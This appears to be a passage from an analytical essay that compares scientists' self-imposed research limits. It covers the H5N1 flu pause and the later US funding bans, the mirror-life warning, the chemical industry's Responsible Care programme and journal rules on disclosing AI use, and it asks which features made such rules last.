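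When the teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, for advice. The panel had no legal power over publication, as Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens with...* Its members first wanted the journals to leave out details that might help someone misuse the work. But in March 2012 they voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by June.

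In the middle of this argument, on 20 January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on research that would make H5N1 more transmissible among mammals, but they did not offer to delay their papers. According to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, they wrote that scientists needed to "clearly explain the benefits of this important research" and the precautions they took. They also wanted to give governments time to respond. Reassurance was therefore one aim of the pause from the start, and some virologists disliked the pause for that reason. Virology Blog's *End of moratorium on influenza H5N1 research* (2013) called it "ill-conceived" and an attempt to quell concern.

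Participants at a WHO meeting in February 2012 recommended continuing the pause until the authorities had clarified the safety conditions for such work. The researchers agreed, and the pause, originally planned for 60 days, lasted a year.

### What the year settled

Most official reviews that year dealt with containment, and experts in different countries reached different conclusions. Advisers to the Dutch government thought the enhanced level 3 precautions in Fouchier's original permit were still adequate. Canada's public health agency required level 4, the highest, for any H5N1 virus that could spread efficiently between people. That October, before American officials had finished their review, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that work should be allowed to resume wherever a government had approved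 it.

The flu researchers set aside much of what had caused the controversy. They regarded the wider questions of oversight, ethics and misuse as general problems of infectious disease research, and saw no reason to delay their own experiments until the world agreed on them. The organisers of Asilomar had also narrowed their agenda, but the participants did discuss laboratory accidents, which were most of the immediate worry in 1975.

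Forty scientists declared the pause over on 23 January 2013. They acknowledged that some countries, including the United States, were not ready. In WFDD's *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research*, Fouchier said the American decision might take one, two or three more years, and asked, "how long do you want us to wait?" The US health department issued its rules four weeks later. Until then, the funder's restrictions kept Kawaoka's work stalled even though the scientists had ended their own pause, while Fouchier could prepare to restart whatever the NIH did not fund.

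Fouchier pointed out that everyone who had signed the original letter also signed the one ending the pause. "All 40 feel that the benefits outweigh the risks," he said, according to MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*. But they were influenza researchers judging their own field, so their agreement could not do much to settle for anyone else whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

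Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible". In CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), he complained that nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits, that the WHO and the NIH had filled their meetings with hand-picked panellists, and that both had failed to hold the broader, Asilomar-style discussion they had promised. Michael Osterholm, a member of the biosecurity panel, trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka to work safely but worried about less careful laboratories that might copy them. "All we have to do is be wrong once," he said. *Nature* published the letter ending the pause alongside an editorial that also regretted the lack of an independent analysis, but said the year had brought closer scrutiny of claims about benefits and better explanations of the precautions.

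Simon Wain-Hobson, who studied HIV at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, asked who would be responsible, and who would pay, if a virus escaped and caused an outbreak. That December, 56 scientists asked the European Commission to begin a risk-benefit analysis. They doubted one of the main claims for the research, that it would help evaluate drugs. They argued that 25 years of work on HIV had shown that only clinical trials could do this for fast-mutating viruses of its type (quoted in Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues, 2022, *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens in...*).

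### Why the missing estimate mattered

The American rules of February 2013 set seven conditions for funding such H5N1 research. For example, the work had to address an important public health question that no safer method could answer, and officials above the funding agency had to review it. The virus also had to be one that could arise by natural evolution, which Epstein considers the most important condition. He calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle because it stops researchers from making a dangerous virus they have dreamed up.

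Some invented figures show why the chance of a virus arising naturally matters. Suppose a natural virus has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a pandemic that would kill 10 million people. That is 100,000 expected deaths, and research that cut the toll by a tenth would prevent 10,000 of them. If the research has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an equally deadly pandemic, it would cause 1,000 expected deaths and be worth doing. But if the virus had only a one in a million chance of arising naturally, the same research would prevent one expected death and still cause 1,000.

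The conclusion also depends on the chance of an accident. If it is 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 10,000, the research causes 20,000 expected deaths, and even the first project does more harm than good. The critics of 2013 wanted an outsider to estimate figures like these. The flu researchers had good arguments that the natural threat was real, but judging the research also required estimates of the other risks and benefits.

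### From the funding pause to the ban

In 2014 American government laboratories reported a series of accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, someone found forgotten vials of smallpox virus at a laboratory on the NIH campus, and H5N1 had contaminated samples of a milder bird flu. The accidents weakened the argument that the best laboratories could be trusted with experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although none of the accidents involved such experiments.

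One group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had made an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks. Another group, Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that laboratories could do the research safely and that its risks and benefits were hard to calculate because its results were unpredictable.

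On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped funding research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Agencies could grant exceptions only for urgent work. The government then commissioned a risk-benefit analysis from a private company, Gryphon Scientific. The company delivered it in April 2016, more than three years after the flu researchers had ended their own pause.

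The health department lifted the funding pause in December 2017, when it introduced a new review for research that might make any pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Over the next seven years the department reviewed only four projects. It approved two with changes, funded a third without its riskiest parts and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might produce such pathogens. Either many of those 63 had misunderstood the definition or the system was missing most of the research it was meant to catch, and Epstein finds neither explanation very reassuring.

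Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the NIH had funded work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where the pandemic began. NIH officials have said that the viruses in this project were too genetically different to have produced the pandemic virus. Nobody has shown definitively whether the pandemic started in a laboratory or a market. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, shouted at each other over whether the United States had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan. Scientists and officials had had nearly ten years to agree on a definition, but Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for work that needed the special review.

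The government issued a broader oversight policy in May 2024, which Epstein objects left out the No Blue Sky principle. On 5 May 2025, before the policy took effect, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and implied that such work might have caused the pandemic, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). Reason (2025) reported that Ebright welcomed the order as a "major step", while others who opposed the research wanted an immediate permanent ban. In July the NIH announced it was suspending funding for 40 experiments.

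### How the 2026 policy works

Officials were supposed to write a replacement policy within 120 days, but they released it on 28 July 2026, almost fifteen months after the order. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for work that seeks to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of several listed ways, or runs a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. The list includes helping an agent spread or resist treatment, and the policy covers threats to crops and animals as well as people. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

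Suppose a vaccine laboratory plans a study that might make a virus spread more easily as a side effect. The lead researcher must declare this in writing. The researcher and a university committee then analyse the risks and benefits and write a plan to prevent the side effect. If the funding agency is interested, the plan goes to a single independent review body for the whole government, which should give its recommendation within 90 days. The agency may fund the study only if the review shows that the study falls outside the prohibited category. If the work later becomes dangerous, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

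The reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work raises no concern. This is a sensible response to how few projects reached reviewers under the earlier system. The penalties are also heavier than those the flu researchers faced in 2012. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and be barred from federal funding for up to five years.

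Galen Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a list of regulated pathogens to an approach based on risk. The 2017 review had already made that move for human pandemic viruses. The larger change is that prohibited research can no longer get funded just because it addresses an important scientific question and has good precautions. Officials will still have to judge what counts as a "substantial risk", and according to a footnote, they should weigh the possible contribution to medical products against the harm. Some of the old arguments will probably recur as disputes over those judgments.

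The policy also has a large gap, because it can only encourage institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. The government concedes that a complete ban would need legislation. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write their detailed rules. In the meantime, NIH is keeping on hold the research it has identified as potentially dangerous.

### Did the flu researchers bring this on themselves?

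The flu researchers ended the pause on their own judgement, with the independent assessment still missing, which made it easier for critics to say that the field had used the year mainly to defend itself. In 1974 the biologists who called for a pause had asked the NIH to write rules, and they held a conference before lifting it. Government rules for the flu research were on the way, but the researchers did not wait the extra month for them.

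A better pause might still have led to the same ban. Officials acted in 2014 because of accidents in government laboratories, and in 2025 after a pandemic whose origin remains disputed. Flu researchers controlled neither event. The independent analysis of 2016 also did not end the argument. Tests on volunteers and mice had helped to show that recombinant DNA was less dangerous than people had feared, but no similarly safe experiment can show how many people an enhanced virus would infect.

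The government also wasted the time it had. It ran a review system that handled less than one project a year, and apparently did little to find out why the number was so low. If the researchers and officials had built a process in 2013 that outsiders trusted, its defenders would have had a stronger case in 2025, though the White House might not have listened.

### An organism nobody can build yet

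Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life mostly uses one form of each. DNA, for instance, normally twists to the right. Chemists can already make some mirror-image DNA and proteins. A mirror organism would consist entirely of such reversed molecules.

Mirror molecules may make good drugs because the body struggles to break them down and is less likely to mount an immune response to them. The same qualities would be alarming in a bacterium, which, unlike a drug, can multiply. Immune systems, many antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria all depend on molecular shapes that fit together, so a mirror bacterium might evade much of what keeps ordinary bacteria in check. In the worst case, it would spread through people, crops and wildlife. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, traces the first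 scientific warnings to 1992.

Some funders had nevertheless paid for early steps towards mirror life. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, to the University of California, San Diego, and Yale University. The grants' aim, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, was "to design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Chinese and European funders were interested too.

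In December 2024, 38 scientists published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report on whether anyone could make mirror bacteria and what might happen if they escaped. The group included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped in 2023 after learning about the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. It also included the genome pioneer Craig Venter, the Nobel laureates Greg Winter and Jack Szostak, and specialists in immunology and ecology, the kinds of experts critics said were missing at Asilomar.

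The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, given what scientists currently understand. Slides published by the National Academies list its other starting points: continuing work on mirror molecules for medicine and on ordinary synthetic cells, studying the risks without moving closer to a mirror organism, and considering controls on technologies that might lead to one. Like CERN's reviewers and unlike the AAAI panel, the group published its reasoning at length, so outsiders could look for mistakes. But it could not test its main claim, because there was no mirror bacterium to study.

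### Meetings, and who pays for them

Conferences soon took up the warning. In February 2025 participants at the Spirit of Asilomar meeting signed an entreaty against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. That June scientists met at the Pasteur Institute, where Margaret Buckingham, who chairs its ethics committee, said that research to create mirror life "should not be pursued" (Institut Pasteur). Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of 'Mirror Life'* (2025) covered a conference in Manchester that autumn. In October more than 125 people, about two-thirds of them online, joined a Washington workshop on safety and security.

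The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which brings together experts worried about the risk, was involved in many of these events. It helped to pay for the Washington workshop, wrote the press release on the Paris conference, and asked the National Academies to hold a workshop, whose proceedings appeared in 2026. Participants in a discussion reported in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) asked who funds the science and who funds the alarm. The question is fair, because laboratories that reviewed their own colliders wanted to run them, whereas a fund created to discuss a danger has reason to keep people talking about it. That is a reason to value reviews by bodies with no such mission, though it does not make the danger less real.

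Responses from funders and authorities varied considerably. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some American funders have refused to support creating mirror life, while the British funding agency UKRI only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The table compares these with the main international and government responses.

| Body | Response | Force |
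|---|---|---|
| Some American funders | Will not pay for the creation of mirror life | Binds their own grants |
| UKRI | Lists mirror biology as a topic with potential for misuse | Guidance to researchers |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommends a precautionary global moratorium | Advice |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Wants a global forum to agree on "red lines" | Advice |
| US government | Bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms | Condition of funding |

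The American funding ban is a single footnote in the July 2026 policy, which treats creating a mirror organism as one way of making a biological agent more harmful. The ban came about nineteen months after the scientists' warning and years before anyone could make a mirror organism, partly because the government was already writing a rule about viruses. It is unclear whether officials would have written a separate rule for mirror life.

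### Where to draw the line

Few scientists now defend making a complete mirror organism. They disagree more about how urgent the danger is and which earlier steps to restrict. No group is known to be trying to build one, and Ireland reports estimates that it would take another 10 to 30 years. A mirror bacterium might starve because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it, but the technical report concludes that no one should rely on this.

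Yizhi Cai of the University of Manchester, who helped to write the warning, wants no restrictions on mirror-image DNA and proteins or on synthetic cell research that doesn't lead directly to mirror bacteria. The university quotes him as saying that such molecules have "immense potential" for science and medicine. By the end of 2025, however, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund was warning that progress in these fields might inadvertently help someone to make a mirror cell. In March 2026, the UN's scientific advisers similarly said that laboratories had already built several basic mirror parts and that further progress could make it easier to assemble a mirror organism.

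Both positions are reasonable. Suppose, as an invented example, that a mirror cell needs 200 parts and laboratories have made 20. A ban on only the finished cell would let them make another 179, and anyone who then ignored the ban would need just one more part. A ban on making any more parts would be much safer, but it might block a drug that needs 25 parts. Regulators could look for a few parts that are very important to a living cell but have little use in medicine. Chemists may disagree about which parts qualify, and one that seems useless today could turn out to be the cheapest way to make a drug.

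The American policy seems to restrict research only at a late stage. It names the creation of mirror organisms, so a project with that aim would lose federal funding, but a laboratory making a mirror protein for a medicine could presumably continue. Purely computational design is also allowed unless it involves foreign countries or institutions of concern.

Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told The Biologist that he was disappointed not to see an immediate moratorium. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a different approach at the Washington workshop, where participants discussed how governance and public dialogue could develop alongside the science and did not debate whether mirror-life work should ever occur. This choice makes it easier to include researchers who dislike bans, but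 it leaves out the option that the 38 scientists had put first.

A national rule also cannot stop another country from going ahead. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work with China and other scientific powers, because the materials and skills are available worldwide and an effort limited to allies could provoke the rivalry it was meant to prevent. The flu researchers faced a milder version of this problem when they resumed work country by country.

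### What each group gave up

The signatories of the flu pause gave up more. They had laboratories, staff and grants for experiments already under way, and they stopped for a year, six times as long as they had first offered. On Downs and colleagues' measure of depth, that was a real concession. But it was temporary, and the signatories had strong professional reasons to end it.

Most of the mirror life group gave up little, since they had never planned to build a mirror cell and could keep working on the useful molecules. Adamala is an exception, and the 2019 grants show that the recommendation went against work that respectable funders had recently supported. The recommendation was therefore more substantial than the Foresight Institute's ban on autonomous replicators, which nobody was close to making. But scientists who decline a project ten years before it becomes possible have no equipment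 to switch off or results to withhold.

Starting this early makes agreement easier but leaves it untested. Mirror bacteria could in principle make mirror drugs cheaply. If a company ever thinks it can build such bacteria, investors and patients will be asked to hold back, as well as a few biologists, and the federal funding ban will not apply if the company takes no federal money.

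## Which features go with lasting rules

Two of the limits scientists proposed for their own fields have lasted more than ten years and survived an open violation. American laboratories still follow rules based on the Asilomar statement, and no scientist has publicly shown evidence of another gene-edited baby since He Jiankui's experiment. The results of the other reviews are either weaker or too recent to judge.

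The table compares ten cases on seven features that might explain the difference. The scores are rough, and it is hard to score a case fairly when you already know how it ended.

| Case | Experiment or product at hand | Specific output | Body ready to adopt it | Standing body to revise it | Outsiders and recorded dissent | Threat of law or liability | Cheap to obey | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
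| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not at first | Lasting rule, much relaxed |
| Foresight Guidelines, 2000 | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No known effect on research |
| Nanomaterial reporting, 2006–09 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Partly | Few volunteers, then compulsory rules |
| Collider reviews, 1999–2008 | Yes | No limits | Not needed | No | Partly | Weak | Nothing to obey | Well-founded reassurance |
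| AAAI panel, 2009 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Nothing to obey | Reassurance and more studies |
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Many signatures, no enforcement |
| Genome-editing summits, from 2015 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes, for most | Norm outlasted a violation, with legal help |
| Stem cell guidelines, from 2006 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | In some countries | Yes, until 2016 | In use, but without the 14-day ban |
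| Flu pause, 2012–13 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Ended after a year; government took over |
| Mirror life warning, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | US funding condition, untested |

"Partly" covers a range of situations. For example, journalists and lawyers attended the 1975 conference and the chair counted the votes against the statement, but the organisers refused to print one working group's full report. The nanomaterial schemes came from governments rather than scientists, but they are useful here because companies were free to ignore them.

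Both lasting limits concerned something researchers could already do, and in both cases legislation was close. The flu pause had these two features too, but it ended after a year. It differed from the recombinant DNA case only in lacking a standing body and outsiders. Those may have helped the DNA rules last, but they may not explain the whole difference. The two pauses were similarly short, and a standing committee on flu might have argued for years without the reassuring experiments that helped the DNA committee.

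Outside participation is a poor predictor of lasting rules. Baskin and colleagues credit the DNA biologists with "unprecedented" openness to other disciplines, the media and the public, but the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 was much more open and reached no common conclusion. Ease of compliance is an even worse predictor. The AI principles and the ban on self-replicating machines required almost nothing and had little visible effect, while the DNA rules delayed experiments that people badly wanted to do.

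### Three pairs of cases

Eminent researchers dominated both the DNA conference and the AAAI panel. Both groups met at Asilomar and discussed a danger that nobody had observed. Grace compared the two fields and found that both debates relied on speculative reasoning, often outside the participants' expertise, so the biologists' danger was not obviously easier to assess than the AI panel's.

The main difference is timing, as the AI panel's chairs pointed out. David Baltimore told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away because they were busy with what was already possible. The AI panel had no experiment waiting for its decision. But it also lacked a specific recommendation, a waiting funder and a legal threat, so comparing the two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most.

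There may have been no body to adopt AI rules partly because there were no rules to adopt. AAAI publishes research, so it could have set conditions for its authors. It has since done so on another subject. According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026), AAAI now tells authors to disclose any use of AI, though its policy gives little guidance on when or where.

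The two nanotechnology efforts make a better comparison because both relied on voluntary cooperation in the same decade. Foresight's guidelines covered machines that did not exist, while the British and American reporting schemes covered materials already on sale. Most companies did not report their materials, so a real product was not enough to make people cooperate. Compulsory rules followed later, but the reporting schemes had both a product and a regulator, and Foresight's guidelines had neither, so this comparison cannot show which of the two mattered.

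The summits and the stem cell society both dealt with human embryos, in the same years and partly under the same laws. The society dropped its 14-day limit in 2021, while the summits' vaguer statement against editing babies is still in place. The society had the clearer rules and a regular procedure for revising them, so if those two features made rules last, its limit should have outlasted the summits' statement.

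A standing body can therefore end a rule as easily as maintain one. Its revisions don't always loosen rules, since the same society tightened its rules on embryo models in 2025. But a limit is more secure when the people it restricts cannot remove it. Britain still has a 14-day limit because only Parliament can change it, and laws in many countries support the norm against gene-edited babies. The comparison between these two cases is imperfect because the society also called for a moratorium on clinical embryo editing in 2015.

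### Grace's eleven factors

Grace collected eleven factors that participants and observers thought had mattered in 1975. Funders cooperated, and scientists feared lawsuits and legislation. Companies were beginning to take an interest, and journalists attended. The organisers limited discussion to scientific questions and gave much of the programme to science itself, which Paul Berg thinks kept people engaged. The field was small, and an earlier conference on tumour viruses had already raised concern. The 1971 film *The Andromeda Strain* had frightened the public, and the Vietnam War and the environmental movement had made many scientists think about their responsibilities.

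Several of these overlap with the features in the table. Grace thinks the funders' role was plausibly quite important, because the NIH provided most of the money and some non-governmental funders imposed the same rules, but also points out that scientists kept to the 1974 pause without any such enforcement.

Other cases cast doubt on some of the remaining factors. Films and novels had prepared the public for dangerous AI far more than for dangerous bacteria, but the AAAI panel treated this as a reason to calm people down. The collider reviews kept strictly to science and proposed no limits. Berg and Baltimore both say that an Asilomar-style conference would not suit stem cell research, where the main disputes are not scientific, and Grace mentions an attempt that apparently failed. Yet the stem cell society's guidelines have been in use for twenty years. Perhaps a society that meets regularly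 can manage a moral dispute that a single conference cannot settle.

Another weakness of the list is that it comes from people who took part in a successful conference, the one in 1975, and they cannot know which failed reviews had the same features. Grace describes the judgements as subjective and based on scattered information.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry provides a much larger test of whether a voluntary code works without penalties. Its American trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s.

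Every company in the association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short. A board member described this as a gentle approach with no force behind it.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They used the emissions reports that American plants had to file from 1987 to 1996 and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

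Companies in the programme polluted more than comparable companies at the start and improved no faster afterwards. One analysis suggested that they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant after King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, so anyone who looked only at members would have thought the programme a great success. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to the companies that had not joined.

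The evidence on accidents is more favourable. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 per cent. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A voluntary code could plausibly work better against explosions than against pollution, because a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant blows up.

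In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory, which should have helped if a lack of checking was the main problem. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible average effect on emissions (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2019). Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents either (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). One possible reason is that inspectors can check only what a code requires, and a company can prove that it has a waste-reduction programme without reducing its waste by much.

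The nuclear power industry's association had stronger backing. King and Lenox report that it twice passed its own findings to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They suspect that effective self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can see what a company does and have no stake in protecting it. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a later summary of King's research from the Tuck School of Business, lists an outside threat, impartial checking and a forum for making new rules as features of effective programmes. The DNA rules had the threat and the forum, but their checking was weak.

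The association also seems to have protected its members' reputations. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Together with the pollution results, this suggests that a voluntary programme can reassure outsiders more than it changes what its members do.

The lesson from companies is, if anything, more worrying for science. Most laboratories publish nothing comparable to a yearly count of toxic emissions, so outsiders would find it harder to notice that a code was having no effect.

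### Asking authors to disclose AI

Academic publishing offers a recent test that involves researchers directly. Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the major publishers began telling authors to disclose any use of AI in their papers. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70 per cent of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on AI, nearly always a disclosure rule. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed using AI in the writing.

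Two-thirds of those 76 papers appeared in journals with AI policies. Since about 70 per cent of the journals had policies, the rules seem to have made little difference to whether authors disclosed AI use. He and Bu also used word patterns to estimate how much text AI had written, and found that its share grew about equally fast in journals with and without policies. That is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because authors can follow a disclosure rule without using AI less. He and Bu didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, so some policies may have been too new to have an effect. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent two years later.

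Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, argue that the figures are low because authors who disclose AI use risk a worse reception, while everyone shares the benefit of a more trustworthy literature. One study found that readers rated manuscripts 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learned that AI had helped. Castellacci and colleagues expect more from research funders, who, unlike publishers, can enforce rules by attaching conditions to grants.

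Computer scientists disclose AI use much more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosures in 40 per cent of the papers that EMNLP, a conference on language processing, accepted in 2025, and in 64 per cent of submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR for 2026. ICLR (2025) had required authors to disclose AI use and warned that it would punish violations. These percentages are not directly comparable with He and Bu's, because the papers are newer and come from a field where using AI is ordinary, but they show that low disclosure is not inevitable.

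But many of the statements contain little information. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three paragraphs, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions, and shared authors did not explain the repetition. They also surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought disclosure most necessary when AI had generated artificial data. Only about 2 per cent of the ICLR statements mentioned that use, while 96.5 per cent mentioned editing the text, which respondents rated among the least necessary things to report. Authors may use AI mostly for editing, but editing is also the easiest use to admit.

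A rule with a penalty had a more obvious effect. In 2026 another large machine learning conference, ICML, rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of its submissions, because people who were supposed to review others' work in return for having these papers considered had broken its rules on using AI for reviews. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announced the rejections on the conference's behalf in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The scientists who run a field's conferences can evidently enforce a rule against their colleagues when they can detect violations and control something those colleagues want.

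### Did the danger just turn out to be small?

Rules may last when the danger turns out to be small and following them becomes easy. The DNA rules fit this pattern well. The NIH removed most of the burdensome restrictions within a few years, which could explain why the rules survived after about 1980. Researchers would probably have rebelled if it had kept them all.

Ease of compliance doesn't explain why people obeyed the rules earlier, when they were still strict. Genentech reorganised its insulin research around them in 1977, even though they did not legally bind private companies. According to Grace, companies followed the rules more rigorously than most academic institutions, partly because they had more money to spend on safety. The NeurIPS AI conference replaced its compulsory impact statement with a checklist after one year, even though the statement took only a paragraph to write.

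### Is it easier in a small field?

Martin Rees, the astronomer who helped calculate the risks of particle collisions, suspects that biologists could agree in 1975 because there were so few of them. Grace reports that he also suspects fiercer competition and commercial pressure would make such a consensus harder today. Some theory supports his point about small numbers. King and Lenox explain that a member of a small group may care enough about the shared benefit to bear much of the burden alone, whereas large groups need penalties to stop people from leaving the work to others.

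Small numbers probably helped both biological pauses. Only a few laboratories had mastered gene cloning in 1974, and 39 flu researchers could speak for most of the work that worried people in 2012. But twelve people wrote the Foresight Guidelines and 25 served on the AAAI panel, and neither group produced a rule that changed research. The DNA rules also lasted after their field grew. By the time thousands of laboratories were cloning genes, few of the researchers bound by the rules had been at Asilomar. Researchers followed the rules because their institutions wanted to keep their grants.

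### Would governments have acted anyway?

Scientists may have been describing rules that were coming anyway, and this explanation is the hardest to dismiss. British officials had their own committee on recombinant DNA before the Asilomar conference, and France regulated nanomaterials without waiting for companies to volunteer. China and many other countries had restricted embryo editing before the first summit.

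But governments do not always act. The US Congress passed none of its recombinant DNA bills, and by December 2026 it had passed no law on the pace of AI development, even though people in the industry had asked the government for help. Scientists also influenced what officials did and when. The NIH took its first DNA rules from the Asilomar statement, and the US ban on funding mirror organisms followed biologists' warning about a risk that officials might not otherwise have noticed for years.

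Self-regulation may also have prevented a stricter law. Grace thinks the 1975 Asilomar conference plausibly averted outside regulation, as its participants wanted. If Congress would otherwise have created a regulator for companies as well as universities, the conference's effect may have been weaker rules, which is not the change its admirers have in mind.

### What ten cases can settle

Seven yes-or-no features can combine in 128 ways, and there are only ten cases here. If none of the features mattered, and a coin toss had decided whether each case had each one, a particular feature would have a 1 in 4 chance of appearing in both of the lasting limits. The chance that at least one of the seven would appear in both is about 87 per cent. The DNA rules and the embryo-editing norm clearly share two features, an experiment at hand and a legal threat, which is about as many as luck alone would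 produce.

The cases are also not independent. Berg and Baltimore helped to organise both the 1975 Asilomar conference and the first genome-editing summit, and Foresight's drafters modelled their work on the NIH rules. Later reviewers copied features of Asilomar because it was famous, whether or not those features had made it work.

A single clear exception can still refute a sweeping claim, even with so few cases. The AAAI panel shows that a small group of respected experts does not always produce a rule. The 14-day limit shows that a clear rule with a standing committee may not last. By the same reasoning, neither small numbers nor low cost can be the whole explanation. More cases of the same kind could not test the idea that governments would have acted anyway, because they would not show what would have happened without each review.

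Changes in the rules within one field would be more informative. ICLR now requires every paper for its 2027 conference to include a section on AI use. Researchers can compare these statements with those from 2026, when 64 per cent of submissions had one. The share will almost certainly rise. But ICLR also gives authors sample wording to show how much detail it expects, so researchers will have to check whether the statements are true as well as count them.
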